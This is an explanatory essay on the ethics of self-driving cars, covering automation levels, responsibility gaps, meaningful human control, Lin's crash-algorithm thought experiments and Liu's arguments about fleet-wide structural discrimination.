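# The ethics of self-driving cars: responsibility and meaningful human control

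## Automated driving, responsibility and control: what the terms mean

The ethics of self-driving cars is the branch of applied ethics that deals with cars in which a computer does some or all of the driving. Much of it concerns two linked questions. When such a car kills or injures someone, who is responsible? And how much control must people keep over the car for it to be fair to hold any of them responsible? The answers depend heavily on what the human in the car has to do, so this section first defines the terms used for automated driving.

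### One trip, six levels

Engineers describe driving automation with a scale that SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle industry, launched in 2014. The scale runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). An ordinary commute can include most of these levels.

A woman drives from a suburb to an office downtown. She does all the driving herself on the streets near her house. The car may warn her about a vehicle in her blind spot or brake briefly in an emergency, but this is still Level 0 because the car doesn't take over any part of the driving for a sustained period. On the freeway she turns on adaptive cruise control, which keeps her distance from the car ahead while she steers. This is Level 1. When she adds lane centering, the car steers, brakes and accelerates at the same time, which is Level 2. She must still watch the road and step in whenever safety requires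 it. By the definitions in PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a short guide from a US public education campaign, she is still driving, "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering".

Then the traffic slows to a crawl. If her car has a "traffic jam chauffeur", a Level 3 feature, she can turn it on and stop driving, but she has to take the wheel again when the system prompts her. The next day she leaves the car at home and hails a driverless taxi, which is Level 4. It works only in certain places and conditions, but within them she will never have to take over, and it may not even have a steering wheel. A Level 5 taxi could drive anywhere and in any weather, but nobody operates one.

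The most important line for ethics is between Levels 2 and 3. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language glossary, gives a simple test: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". A Level 2 car is partly automated. It steers, brakes and accelerates, but a human must supervise it at all times. In a self-driving car, the computer does all the driving, at least on some roads, without a human watching in order to intervene. Level 3 fits this definition only awkwardly, because nobody has to watch the road but somebody has to be ready to take over.

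According to SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the level of automation depends on which feature is running, so the commuter's car went from Level 0 to Level 3 in one morning. SAE also defines the human's role by what the design expects of her, regardless of what she does, so someone who ignores the road with cruise control on is still the driver. That definition makes sense in an engineering standard. It establishes who is supposed to watch the road, but not whether people can keep watching when the car rarely needs them, or how much blame they deserve when their attention drifts.

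### What is on the roads in late 2026

Both kinds of car are in daily use, but private owners mostly have the supervised kind. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) point out in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* that most driving automation on sale is Level 2. The names of these systems can mislead. Tesla states on its product page, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, that the system needs active driver supervision and "does not make the vehicle autonomous". Tesla still uses that name in the United States, but German objections led it to switch to "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe, as Lambert (2026) reported in October in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*.

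Tesla has promised owners unsupervised driving for years. According to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*, the current target is the second quarter of 2027, and even then the plan is for owners to add their cars to a taxi fleet that Tesla manages. That fleet operates in six US metropolitan areas, mostly in small zones, and still uses safety drivers in the San Francisco Bay Area.

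Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is further along with driverless taxis. Compton (2026) reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that its service reached 14 cities in September 2026. By November it was giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets but none on freeways, for reasons Sataua (2026) explains in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. On November 5, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a California freeway, and in a separate incident one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, and Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions.

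Waymo also reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher whom Sataua interviewed, cautions that the software keeps changing, so the older data may come from what is effectively a different product. He also objects to the word "autonomous", because remote staff can help a car in trouble. This matters ethically because even a much safer car will sometimes injure people, and a human may have had a part in the ride even if the driver's seat was empty.

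Level 3 is the category in between. Mercedes and BMW have dropped it for now in Germany, according to Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*, a German trade report. In China, the carmaker BYD has a licence for Level 3 at up to 120 km/h, but Matta notes in *BYD gegen Mercedes* that it covers only test drives. So the practical questions are currently mostly about the driver who supervises a car that steers itself and the passenger who neither drives nor supervises.

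### Responsibility, moral and legal

Suppose a driverless taxi hits a cyclist. A court may find the company legally liable and order it to pay her hospital bills. Whether anyone deserves blame is a separate question of moral responsibility. In *The responsibility gap*, a 2004 article in *Ethics and Information Technology*, Matthias gives two standard accounts of moral responsibility. On the first, a responsible person should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs when asked. On the second, which follows the philosopher P. F. Strawson, a responsible person is someone toward whom resentment, gratitude, censure or praise is appropriate.

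One kind of responsibility can exist without the other because they require different amounts of control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, note that some forms of liability, such as strict liability (liability without proof of fault), require only a fairly simple causal connection between a person and the harm. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A legislature could therefore make the taxi company pay for every injury, which would compensate the cyclist but might still leave her with no one to resent.

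Responsibility can also be backward-looking or forward-looking. Backward-looking responsibility means answering for what has happened by giving an account of it, accepting blame and making amends. This gets harder as machines get more complicated, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* says of computing in general. Forward-looking responsibility is the duty to shape what happens next. California's order to Waymo mainly concerned this second kind. Nobody had been injured, and the state did not ask for anyone to be blamed. It required the company to show that its cars can deal safely with construction zones and emergency vehicles before they go back on the freeway.

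### Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap

A responsibility gap arises when a machine does harm and no human can fairly be held responsible for it. Matthias's article on learning machines in general is the classic statement of the idea. His examples are an elevator, a Mars rover, a program that diagnoses lung cancer and a robot dog.

He starts with the principle that it is fair to hold a person responsible only if she has control, meaning that she knows the relevant facts, can decide freely, and has real alternatives. Ordinary machines fit this principle well because the user learns from the operating manual what the machine will do, which transfers control from the maker to her. Someone who burns his house down while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because common knowledge about candles gives users no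 reason to expect an explosion.

Sometimes nobody has control over a vehicle when an accident happens. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle through a sandstorm on Mars, using radio signals that take twenty minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss, as it does for accidents generally through taxes and insurance.

Machine learning reduces the maker's control. A programmer who writes all the code herself can inspect it, so the errors are hers. With a neural network, she can't read what the machine has learned, because the information is stored in a large table of numerical weights. She can only test the network and examine its output. With reinforcement learning, where a system improves by trial and error, the machine may go on learning after delivery, and mistakes are then part of how it works. Matthias describes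 an elevator system that learns traffic patterns in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer might be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the best possible, yet have had no way to predict or prevent that wait.

Users also lose control when a machine works too fast for them to supervise or uses information they lack. In other cases, supervision would defeat the machine's purpose. The cancer program is meant for places with no pathologist, so requiring a pathologist to check each result would make it useless there.

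Matthias concludes that there is a responsibility gap, because responsibility requires control and neither maker nor user has enough control over a growing class of machine actions. He thinks society cannot realistically give such machines up, so it will face harms for which blaming anyone would be unjust. Of his examples, a robot dog is the closest to a car. The dog learns that galloping saves battery power, gallops around an apartment and injures a child. The manufacturer didn't teach it to gallop, and the parents only switched it on.

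Part of Matthias's argument carries over easily to cars. He says in a footnote that statistics about a machine's performance do not answer the responsibility question, since they guarantee nothing about the individual case. By that reasoning, Waymo's record over 270 million miles, however good, gives nobody control over the next collision. Other parts look weaker, because if a company trains a car's network in advance and freezes it before release, the car is more predictable than an elevator that keeps learning, though its weights are just as hard to read. The choice between using such machines and giving them up also leaves out partial restrictions, such as California's decision to close freeways to Waymo and leave city streets open.

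The most doubtful step is probably the inference that someone who could not predict a particular harm is not responsible for it. A company that puts thousands of cars on the street knows that some of them will hit someone, and it controls the decision to put them there. Matthias allows that the elevator company might be responsible for selling such elevators without proper warnings, but he sets this aside as a different point. For cars it may be the main point, and much of the later disagreement over whether the responsibility gap exists is about it.

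### From weapons to cars

A partly automated car raises nearly the opposite worry. The person in the driver's seat does less of the driving than earlier drivers did but keeps full legal responsibility, which George and colleagues describe as a tension. Long stretches of passive watching lower people's vigilance and slow their reactions, so the design reduces the attention it depends on. A human presence is evidently not enough, so we also need to specify what kind of control the person must have. Philosophers now call this "meaningful human control", a phrase that came from a debate about weapons.

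Autonomous weapons are robots that, once launched, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapon systems, according to Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, and by 2014 it was central to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven group the objections to these weapons into three. Robots may be unable to make the distinctions that the laws of war require, such as between soldiers and civilians. It may be wrong in principle to let a machine decide over life and death. And when something goes wrong, there may be nobody to hold responsible, which is Matthias's responsibility gap in a military setting. Article 36 responded to all three objections with the principle that "humans not computers and their algorithms should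 ultimately remain in control", and so remain morally responsible.

Diplomats and scholars liked the principle, but it was vague. Some writers held that a human must decide on each individual attack shortly before it happens. Others thought careful planning of the operation could be enough. Applied to cars, the stricter view would require a human decision at every dangerous moment, which would rule out driverless taxis.

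Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, tried to supply the missing theory, which they meant from the start to cover cars. One of their opening examples is a 2016 crash that killed the driver of a car in automated mode, after the system mistook a large white truck for part of the sky. They argue that a person can be "in the loop" without having control. Someone who pushes a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop, and so is someone who can intervene but has no realistic idea of what the machine can do. The second description fits many drivers. The law cannot solve the problem by naming a responsible person anyway, since punishing people who lacked control is unfair and may not hold up in court.

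Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven based their theory of meaningful human control on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of guidance control, which comes from the philosophy of free will. On this account, a person is responsible for an act when it comes from her own decision-making mechanism and that mechanism responds to reasons. Fischer and Ravizza are compatibilists, who hold that people can be responsible even if their actions have ordinary causes. A compatibilist can therefore accept that a highly automated car could in principle stay under human control. If responsibility instead required a special human power outside the causal order, handing any decision to a computer might destroy it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's two conditions for control are that the system responds to human reasons (tracking) and that a suitable human is answerable for it (tracing).

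It is reasonable to extend the arguments about autonomous weapons to self-driving cars, but they do not all apply equally well. Worries about competence and responsibility carry over with little change. The objection in principle to machines deciding that someone should die applies less easily, because cars are not built to kill and braking badly does not involve such a decision.

### The main authors and their methods

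The American philosopher Patrick Lin works largely with thought experiments, mostly imagined crashes in which a programmer must decide in advance whom a car will hit. Such a case can isolate one moral consideration or show that an appealing rule has a bad result, but it isn't evidence of how often such crashes happen.

Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids, two philosophers who have often written together, examine whether programming a car resembles the trolley problem, the puzzle of why killing one person to save five seems permissible in some cases and wrong in others. They also examine what automated cars and human drivers owe each other on shared roads. Hin-Yan Liu, a legal scholar, examines what happens when one programmed choice governs a whole fleet. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio developed the Delft theory further by applying it to dual-mode vehicles, which either a person or the automated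 system can drive. Like Matthias's article, this work is mainly conceptual argument. Such argument can show what a set of premises implies, and where two people who seem to disagree are using a word differently. But it often relies on factual premises, such as the claim that nobody can predict what a learning machine will do, and these need to be checked with evidence from outside philosophy.

Investigating a real crash can establish who knew what and who could have intervened, and one well-documented case is enough to refute a claim that something never happens. But crashes are a poor guide to how often something happens, and George and colleagues add that analysing a crash afterwards misses the moment-to-moment interaction between driver and car.

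In their own experiment, the researchers put 24 people in a driving simulator, had the automation steer toward a motorcyclist without warning, and asked the drivers afterwards how much control and responsibility they had felt. The participants were young and came from one university community, so the researchers treat the results as preliminary. A larger sample would fix that, but it would not show who was at fault, because a driver can be at fault without feeling responsible, or feel guilty about a crash she could not have prevented.

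## Imagined crashes: Lin on programmed choices and Liu on their effects across a fleet

A crash algorithm is the part of a car's programming that determines how it behaves when a collision is likely or unavoidable. The simplest one would tell the car to brake and, if that isn't enough, hand control back to a human. In *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, Lin (2016) argues that these two instructions will sometimes fail, and that anyone who writes better ones has to make value judgments. He offers a series of imagined crashes rather than a finished set of rules, and most of them challenge a principle that sounds reasonable at first.

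### Why braking is not always enough

On a wet road, or with a truck close behind, braking hard can be more dangerous than steering around an obstacle or driving over it. A driver who has been reading or napping may need far more time to take control than an emergency allows. Some collisions are unavoidable, such as when a pedestrian steps out just ahead of the car. Nyholm (2018), in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, accepts this reasoning and adds that even a road with only self-driving cars would have crashes, because heavy objects moving at high speed cannot always stop. He compares leaving out crash algorithms to leaving the lifeboats off the Titanic because it was "unsinkable".

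"Always brake" is itself a crash algorithm. It puts the risk on whoever is in front of the car and whoever is following it, and a programmer who adopts it has decided that this is acceptable. That remains true even if braking works in the great majority of emergencies. Lin also distrusts arguments that only count outcomes, such as the argument that this success rate justifies a few bad results.

An ordinary emergency can involve many such decisions. Lin takes the example of an animal on the road. Deer alone cause more than a million car accidents a year in the United States, by the estimates he cites. The choice depends on whether there is time to stop, how close the vehicle behind is, and what the animal is. Hitting a squirrel is safer than swerving, but hitting a deer may injure the people in the car, and most people would want to spare a dog. Swerving right may put the car in a ditch or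 against a tree, which is worse with three children on board than with one adult, and swerving left may put it in the path of oncoming traffic.

To turn the answers into an action, a programmer writes a cost function, which assigns a cost to each possible outcome. The software uses it to calculate the expected cost of each option and choose the lowest. Better sensors can improve the probabilities used in this calculation, but people still have to decide how much a dog's life is worth compared with a small risk to a passenger. Lin thinks they should do so openly.

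### A girl, a grandmother and two motorcyclists

In Lin's opening case, a car must swerve left into an eight-year-old girl or right into an 80-year-old grandmother. The one it hits will die, and if it goes straight, both will. Many people would spare the girl because she has most of her life ahead of her. But engineers who belong to the IEEE, a large professional association, pledge not to discriminate by age, and Lin doubts that German law would let a company sell a car with such a preference. Going straight kills one more person than swerving, and it looks even worse if Lin adds 10 or 100 pedestrians ahead. He also considers choosing at random, but finds it troubling because it ignores any reasons there may be for sparing one person over the other.

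The case tests whether a programmer can minimise harm and still treat people equally. Counting deaths gives a tie, so harm minimisation yields an answer only if the programmer also counts something like remaining years of life, which the professional code seems to forbid. Random choice looks better here than Lin allows, because if age is irrelevant, a programmer who leaves the choice to chance ignores no legitimate reason, at least in the case as he describes it.

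The motorcyclist case is harder because this time harm minimisation gives a definite answer. A car is about to crash and can swerve into a rider with a helmet or one without. The helmet makes almost no difference to the people in the car, but it greatly improves the rider's chance of survival. A car that minimises harm will therefore hit the rider with the helmet.

Lin objects that hitting the rider with the helmet penalises her for being careful. It may also encourage riders to leave their helmets at home. A programmer could have the car hit the other rider instead because he was reckless, but the programmer would then be judging what people deserve rather than reducing harm. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall 2016) discusses the same case, which Nyholm credits to an earlier paper by Goodall. Goodall, a transport engineer, concludes that a car should perhaps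 ignore some information even when using it would save lives, or else that "maximise safety" is too simple a goal.

### Crash optimisation as targeting

Lin uses the term "crash optimisation" to mean choosing the action that will probably do the least harm once a crash is unavoidable. He argues that any version of it involves a preference for hitting some kinds of things over others. If the maker puts its own customers first, the car should hit the lightest object available, such as a Mini Cooper rather than a truck, or a girl rather than a grandmother. If the maker puts everyone else first, the car should hit something heavy and well built, such as a Volvo SUV, and avoid a Ford Pinto, which was prone to exploding on impact. The Volvo's owner then faces extra risk because she bought a safe car.

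This is why Lin compares crash optimisation to targeting. In a 2014 article quoted in Stanford CIS's *You or the pedestrian*, he wrote that crash optimisation "seems an awful lot like a targeting algorithm" of the sort that guides military weapons. In the 2016 chapter, he calls it only "somewhat related" to the military sense. The weaker wording seems right, because a weapon is supposed to hit its target, whereas everyone involved would prefer that the car hit nothing. But in both cases somebody ranked categories of things to strike beforehand, which matters morally.

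### The school bus at the cliff

Suppose you are riding in a self-driving car on a narrow road beside a cliff. A school bus with 28 children comes around a corner, partly in your lane. The car can brake and hit the bus, which puts everyone at risk, or it can drive off the cliff, which will certainly kill you and nobody else.

Lin works out what the car should do if, as consequentialists think, the right act is the one with the best results. The collision would endanger 30 people (the children, the bus driver and you). If each has a one-in-three chance of dying, the expected number of deaths is 30 × 1/3 = 10, compared with one if the car drives off the cliff. So the car should sacrifice you, and it should do so whenever the average risk of dying in the collision is higher than one in 30.

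He then replaces the bus with a passenger car carrying five people, so six people are at risk, including you. He says that the odds are the same but uses one in ten, which gives 6 × 1/10 = 0.6 deaths. Because that is less than one, he concludes that the car should stay on the road and accept the collision. At the original odds of one in three, the result is 6 × 1/3 = 2 deaths, so by the same reasoning the car should drive off the cliff here too.

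Using a one-in-ten risk of death throughout fixes the slip. The bus collision then has 3 expected deaths and the car collision has 0.6, so both of Lin's verdicts stand. But with six people the answer changes at a risk of one in six, so the software would need to estimate crash severity accurately enough to tell whether the risk was above or below that level. Expected deaths also don't show who bears the risk. By going off the cliff, the car raises your chance of dying from one in three to certainty and lowers everyone else's to zero.

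Lin is more interested in consent than in counting lives. If you were driving and had time to think, you might choose to go off the cliff yourself, but it's different if the car makes that choice and you never knew it could. He calls such a sacrifice "perhaps noble if voluntary, but criminal if not", and wants manufacturers to explain in advance that self-sacrifice may be a feature of the car. That would be fair to a buyer who reads the explanation, but it's less clear how it helps someone who hails a driverless taxi for ten minutes. It does nothing for the children on the bus, who haven't been asked either and would be in danger from a car set to protect its occupants.

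### A car that dodges and a car that takes over

Few people would object to a rule that a car should avoid a collision if it can do so safely. Lin imagines a car waiting at an intersection while children cross in front of it. A pickup truck is about to hit it from behind, which would damage the car and perhaps give its occupant whiplash. The car follows its rule and turns right, out of danger. The truck continues through the intersection and kills a couple of the children.

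Lin compares this to taking away a shield that someone was holding in front of a stream of gunfire. The car removed the obstacle that protected the children, though it did not hit anyone itself. A better rule would have to account for people whom the car happens to be shielding, and sometimes it would have to keep the car where it is and let the occupant take the blow. Even a rule about self-protection therefore requires a decision about how much the occupant owes to strangers.

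In another case, a human driver is about to run over five pedestrians, through malice or inattention. The car's crash-avoidance system takes control and swerves in the only direction it can, killing one pedestrian who would otherwise have been unharmed. A consequentialist would approve of the swerve. Someone who thinks killing is worse than letting die may not, because the driver would have killed the five, whereas the manufacturer has arguably killed the one. The case closely resembles the trolley problem, and philosophers disagree about how much that problem can teach programmers.

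Lin points out that the distinction between killing and letting die matters to carmakers because of liability. The maker may be responsible for killing one person if the system acts, whereas it perhaps only lets five people die if the system stays off. A cautious legal department might therefore prefer the worse outcome. But the distinction is less sharp here than in the philosophical examples, because a company that sells a system to prevent collisions, and designs it not to act when five people are in the way, bears some responsibility for what happens to them.

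### The programmer and the startled driver

A human driver has almost no time to think in an emergency. If she swerves to avoid a small animal and kills a family in oncoming traffic, Lin thinks criminal prosecution is unlikely, because the driver reacted by instinct, without bad intent or negligence. A programmer can't claim to have acted on instinct, because she may be working a year or more before the crash, without urgency, and can consult other people. Lin therefore expects better decisions from the programmer, even if the car ends up doing exactly what a frightened human would have done.

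That much is persuasive, but his next step is more doubtful. He says that the programmer in the case of the children at the intersection either knew the rule could have this result, which someone could construe as premeditated homicide, or didn't realise it, which would be gross negligence. This leaves out what is probably the normal situation, in which a careful programmer knows that a rule will prevent many injuries but will also, very rarely, contribute to a death in circumstances she can't list in advance. She doesn't intend the death, and she may have tested the rule as thoroughly as anyone could ask. Her main question is how the rule spreads risk over everyone who will ever meet one of these cars, and a description of a single crash can't answer it.

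### From one crash to a fleet

Liu (2018), in *Three Types of Structural Discrimination Introduced by Autonomous Vehicles*, starts from this limitation. A human driver's choice in an emergency affects one crash, and other drivers in similar emergencies will choose differently. But a manufacturer can put the same code into every car it sells, so that they all respond the same way in that kind of crash. A choice that is defensible in a single case may therefore be unjust as a policy. A driver who swerves away from the girl and toward the grandmother could give reasons that most people would accept, but a national fleet that always does so places extra risk on old people as a group.

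Liu describes three ways this could happen. The company may write the rule centrally and distribute it. Cars may share a strategy that one of them has learned. Learning algorithms with similar goals and constraints may also arrive at similar behaviour without any coordination, even if different companies trained them. He expects the hand-written rules to be easier to correct, since somebody can find the line of code and change it.

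Some invented numbers can illustrate the effect. Suppose that on 1,000 occasions a vehicle must hit one of two motorcyclists, one with a helmet and one without, and that the collision kills 30% of riders with helmets and 60% of those without. Human drivers react differently from one another, and happen to hit each kind of rider 500 times. The cars in a fleet all follow a rule to minimise deaths.

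| Invented example | Helmeted riders hit | Unhelmeted riders hit | Helmeted deaths | Unhelmeted deaths | Total deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 varied human choices | 500 | 500 | 150 | 300 | 450 |
| One rule in every car | 1,000 | 0 | 300 | 0 | 300 |

The rule saves 150 lives, which counts strongly in its favour. It also doubles the deaths among riders who wore helmets and removes all the danger to those who didn't. This isn't visible in any single crash, because in each one the car hits the rider more likely to survive.

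Lin's worry about incentives also looks weaker given how rarely such crashes would presumably happen. A rider would be better off without a helmet in this one type of crash, but dilemmas like this would be a very small share of motorcycle accidents. A helmet still helps in all the others, so a sensible rider would keep wearing it. The complaint about fairness still applies, because it doesn't depend on anyone changing their behaviour.

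### Liu's objection to "targeting"

Liu agrees with much of what Lin says about crash optimisation but thinks "targeting" is often the wrong word for it, for three reasons. First, targeting is an intentional act against someone identified beforehand, while the choice in a crash is forced, made under severe time pressure, and need not be directed at any particular victim. Second, targeting is largely decided in advance and independently of context, while the circumstances of a crash limit what the car can do. Third, a program only makes some outcomes more likely than others and does not determine who will be hurt.

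The point about probability is the best of these. A rule favouring collisions with Volvos raises the risk for every Volvo owner but doesn't single out any one of them. The point about time pressure is weaker because it applies to the car, whereas Lin's complaint was about the programmer, who has plenty of time. Liu himself notes that crash optimisation settles the course of action beforehand. The disagreement is perhaps smaller than it looks, since Lin was mostly talking about categories of vehicles and people, and Liu's language of allocating risk fits those cases better. But Liu does not rule out targeting in the full sense, and his best-known thought experiment shows how a fleet might come to do this.

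### The immunity device

Minimising deaths counts each person equally. Liu asks what would happen if programmers tried to maximise the well-being of society instead. After the chemist Lavoisier was guillotined, the mathematician Lagrange remarked that cutting off his head had taken only an instant, but a hundred years might not produce another like it. If a car has to hit somebody, society might prefer that it avoid someone like Lavoisier.

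A manufacturer could issue an "immunity device", a small transmitter that tells approaching cars who is carrying it. A car on course to hit the bearer would turn away, and its software would then have to choose among the people nearby. Liu introduced the idea in a 2016 conference paper, *Structural discrimination and autonomous vehicles*, where personal beacons signal people's identity and potentially their relative worth. He means it as a warning, and admits he worries that describing the scheme might help bring it about.

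The device protects the person carrying it only while few people have one. If everyone on the street is immune, immunity no longer helps the car choose whom to hit. Liu therefore expects a ranking to replace simple immunity, so that the highest-ranked pedestrian is safe. Once everyone has a rank, the car doesn't need to compare people pair by pair. It can steer toward the lowest-ranked person within reach, which is outright targeting.

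Someone would have to assign the ranks. Liu considers basing them on merit, but he thinks money is a more likely basis, given who builds the cars. Companies might offer protection through loyalty programmes, or insurers might sell it. A public authority might award points for good conduct and deduct them as punishment. In a closed market, anyone who wanted more safety would have to buy it from other people, who would then have less.

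This differs from the ways rich people already buy safety. A person who hires a bodyguard does not directly pass the danger on to a neighbour. An essay on Liu's work published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, draws a similar contrast with health insurance, where a rich customer's higher premium may even subsidise other people's care. The buyer of an immunity device pays for the car to hit someone else. The essayist is uncomfortable with this but hesitates to call for a ban, partly because a car in an unavoidable crash will still hit somebody, and a ban wouldn't settle who should bear that risk.

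### Occupants, fleets and streets

The IEET essay defines structural discrimination as a whole system placing undue burdens on a particular group, even if nobody intends it. Liu's article describes three types. One is the fleet-wide pattern, and the immunity device is the deliberate form of it. The other two concern the people inside the car and the design of cities.

In the usual trolley cases, a bystander with nothing to gain makes the decision. For a self-driving car, the decision belongs to the maker, who wants to sell the car, and perhaps to the occupant, who wants to survive. Liu argues that this changes the question from which pedestrian the car should spare to which pedestrian would do the least damage to the passenger. Since the maker and the customer want the same thing, neither has a commercial reason to defend the interests of people outside the car.

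A real episode suggests that the pressure exists. Nyholm recounts that in 2016 a Mercedes representative, Christoph von Hugo, said at a motor show that the company's self-driving cars would always put their owners first. After an outcry, he said the remark had been taken out of context. So public opinion can push companies the other way, at least when they state their plans openly.

*Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) argues against such a policy on moral grounds. Reducing deaths and injuries is the generally accepted aim, but the paper argues that firms must also distribute risk fairly, which rules out systematically favouring a car's occupants over people in other vehicles, including those driven by humans. Lin mentions a reason to go further and favour the people outside the car. Whoever brings the machine onto a public road has introduced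 the risk, and arguably ought to bear more of it.

The last type has little to do with crash algorithms. Liu fears that cities will rebuild their streets around self-driving cars and push other people out. He cites the laws against jaywalking that spread with the American car industry in the 1920s. He also retells Langdon Winner's account of how the planner Robert Moses had bridges over the Long Island parkways built too low for buses, which kept poor and black New Yorkers away from a public beach. Copenhagen's automated metro works well partly because no one may walk on its tracks, and cities could ban pedestrians from streets for the same reason. These analogies are not evidence of what cities will do, but the historical examples show why Liu is worried, since a bridge stays up for generations and is much harder to undo than a law.

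### Does the argument need cars that recognise people?

Most of Liu's argument does not depend on science fiction. A helmet rule requires only a car that can recognise a helmet, and favouring the occupant requires no knowledge about anyone outside. Other examples require more. The immunity device requires a car that can find out who is in front of it, and the case of the girl and the grandmother requires one that can at least estimate ages.

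The clearest examples come from ordinary driving. Goodall describes a 2014 patent for a car that, when it is in the middle lane with a large truck on its left and a small car on its right, moves slightly toward the small car, presumably because a crash with it would be less severe. Over millions of miles, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes than drivers of small cars, and no one would have consulted either group. In his second example, a car leaves a longer gap behind vehicles that do a lot of damage in a collision. Heavier vehicles tend to do more damage, so this rule could eventually lead to more crashes with small, cheap cars, and these would mainly affect poorer people if they own most of those cars.

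These examples don't involve an emergency, and the software doesn't identify anybody. They are still partly hypothetical, because a patent does not prove that any car on the road behaves this way, and Goodall's point about income is conditional.

*Algorithmic decision-making in AVs* (2019), a review of the ethical and technical literature, describes another way that cars could treat people differently, using only a map. In the United States, damages for a death depend partly on the income lost by the victim's dependents. A manufacturer that wanted to keep its legal bills steady could therefore adjust how its cars drive to the average income of each district, which presumably means driving more carefully where people earn more. The review also describes unintended bias. If a group is under-represented in the training data, the system may classify its members less accurately, and every car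 in a fleet with the same software would repeat the mistake.

Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, asked people how a car should divide such risks. Each participant in a representative German sample saw a picture of a self-driving car between two other road users and could move it left or right in 99 small steps. Moving the car closer to one road user made a collision with that one more likely, and any collision would kill everybody involved. The overall probability of a crash was lowest in the middle position. The study analysed only the answers of the 1,807 people, out of 4,104, who answered both control questions correctly.

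On average, participants moved the car toward the vehicle with fewer people in it, by roughly two steps for each extra passenger on the other side, rather than just choosing the safest position. They also gave a cyclist slightly more room than they gave a lone car driver. The results were much the same when participants imagined themselves inside the self-driving car, although this meant accepting a higher risk of dying. This is some evidence against the view that customers will always insist on being protected first, but the participants faced no real risk, and real buyers may be less generous.

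Moving a slider a couple of steps changes the risk only slightly. But Krügel and Uhl take up the idea of a "statistical trolley", which they credit to earlier work by Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues. The idea is that if a traffic situation occurs a million times, some crashes are unavoidable, and the car's usual position helps determine who has them. In this version, Liu's argument doesn't require cars to recognize individuals or even face a dilemma. It is also less troubling, because the burden falls on broad categories such as people who drive alone or own small cars. Whether that is discrimination or only an uneven spread of risk depends on who those people are.

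### Replies and proposed remedies

According to Liu's argument, as set out in the IEET essay, a rule will probably have a discriminatory effect if people choose it without thinking about discrimination and most cars follow it. Crash algorithms are likely to meet both conditions, so they will probably discriminate, even if nobody means them to. The essayist finds this plausible but notices an unstated assumption that human drivers' choices today vary enough to cancel out. Nobody knows whether they do. In the invented example, if 900 of the 1,000 human drivers had already hit the rider with the helmet, the fleet's rule would have changed little.

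Different manufacturers might also adopt different rules. The essayist imagines that every BMW minimises harm while every Audi follows fixed moral principles. If 60% of the cars swerve toward the helmet and 40% away from it, then with the same invented numbers, 600 riders with helmets and 400 without are hit, and 420 people die. This spreads the crashes more evenly than a single rule would, but more people die. Two or three policies are also still far fewer than the number of human drivers. Liu expects limited variety because he thinks the industry will settle on a few platforms, as the personal computer industry did.

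The car could also choose at random. That would bring back the even split in the table and its 450 deaths, so equal treatment would mean 150 more deaths than the harm-minimising rule. Liu suggests that chance could be a buffer against discrimination, but he later calls randomness a lazy solution, because cars will still coordinate or converge and the problem will turn up somewhere else. This objection is hard to follow if the car tosses a fair coin between two riders, since identical cars would still hit each rider half the time. It makes more sense if the randomness covers only emergencies and a fixed rule still governs lane position and following distance.

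Liu also considers decentralising the code, or letting occupants choose their own settings and take responsibility for the results. Nyholm reports that Jason Millar wants a car to act as a proxy for its owner's ethical outlook, and that Giuseppe Contissa and colleagues have proposed an "ethical knob" that users can turn. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller reply that everyone has a selfish reason to want one shared setting, since coordinated cars would give each person the best chance of surviving. Lin has called personal settings a "terrible idea" because some people might choose theirs on racist grounds. Nyholm suggests a compromise in which people may choose within limits, for instance to be more altruistic than the rules require. For Liu's purposes, the knob would restore some variety across the fleet, but it would give the decision to the person in the car, who has the most to gain from favouring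 herself.

Regulators could prohibit certain criteria outright. According to *Algorithmic decision-making in AVs*, ethical rules that the German government released in 2017 allow cars to minimise damage but not to discriminate by personal characteristics. Under the rules, a car also should not "unconditionally save the driver". This would exclude a preference for the girl over the grandmother, and presumably an immunity device. Wearing a helmet or driving a small car is less clearly a personal characteristic. The review also points out that a car that ignores facts about people may be worse at predicting how badly it will hurt them.

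Liu doubts that existing discrimination law can help. He relies on American court decisions about city planning, which required people to prove both that a policy had hurt one group more than another and that the authorities intended this. Nobody intends the combined effect of thousands of separate crashes. Liu may be too pessimistic, since the 2019 review describes American anti-discrimination law as covering unequal results as well as unequal treatment. The prospects probably depend on which law applies. Liu also mentions a further problem for pedestrians, which is that such laws usually protect innate characteristics, and lacking access to a self-driving car is hardly one.

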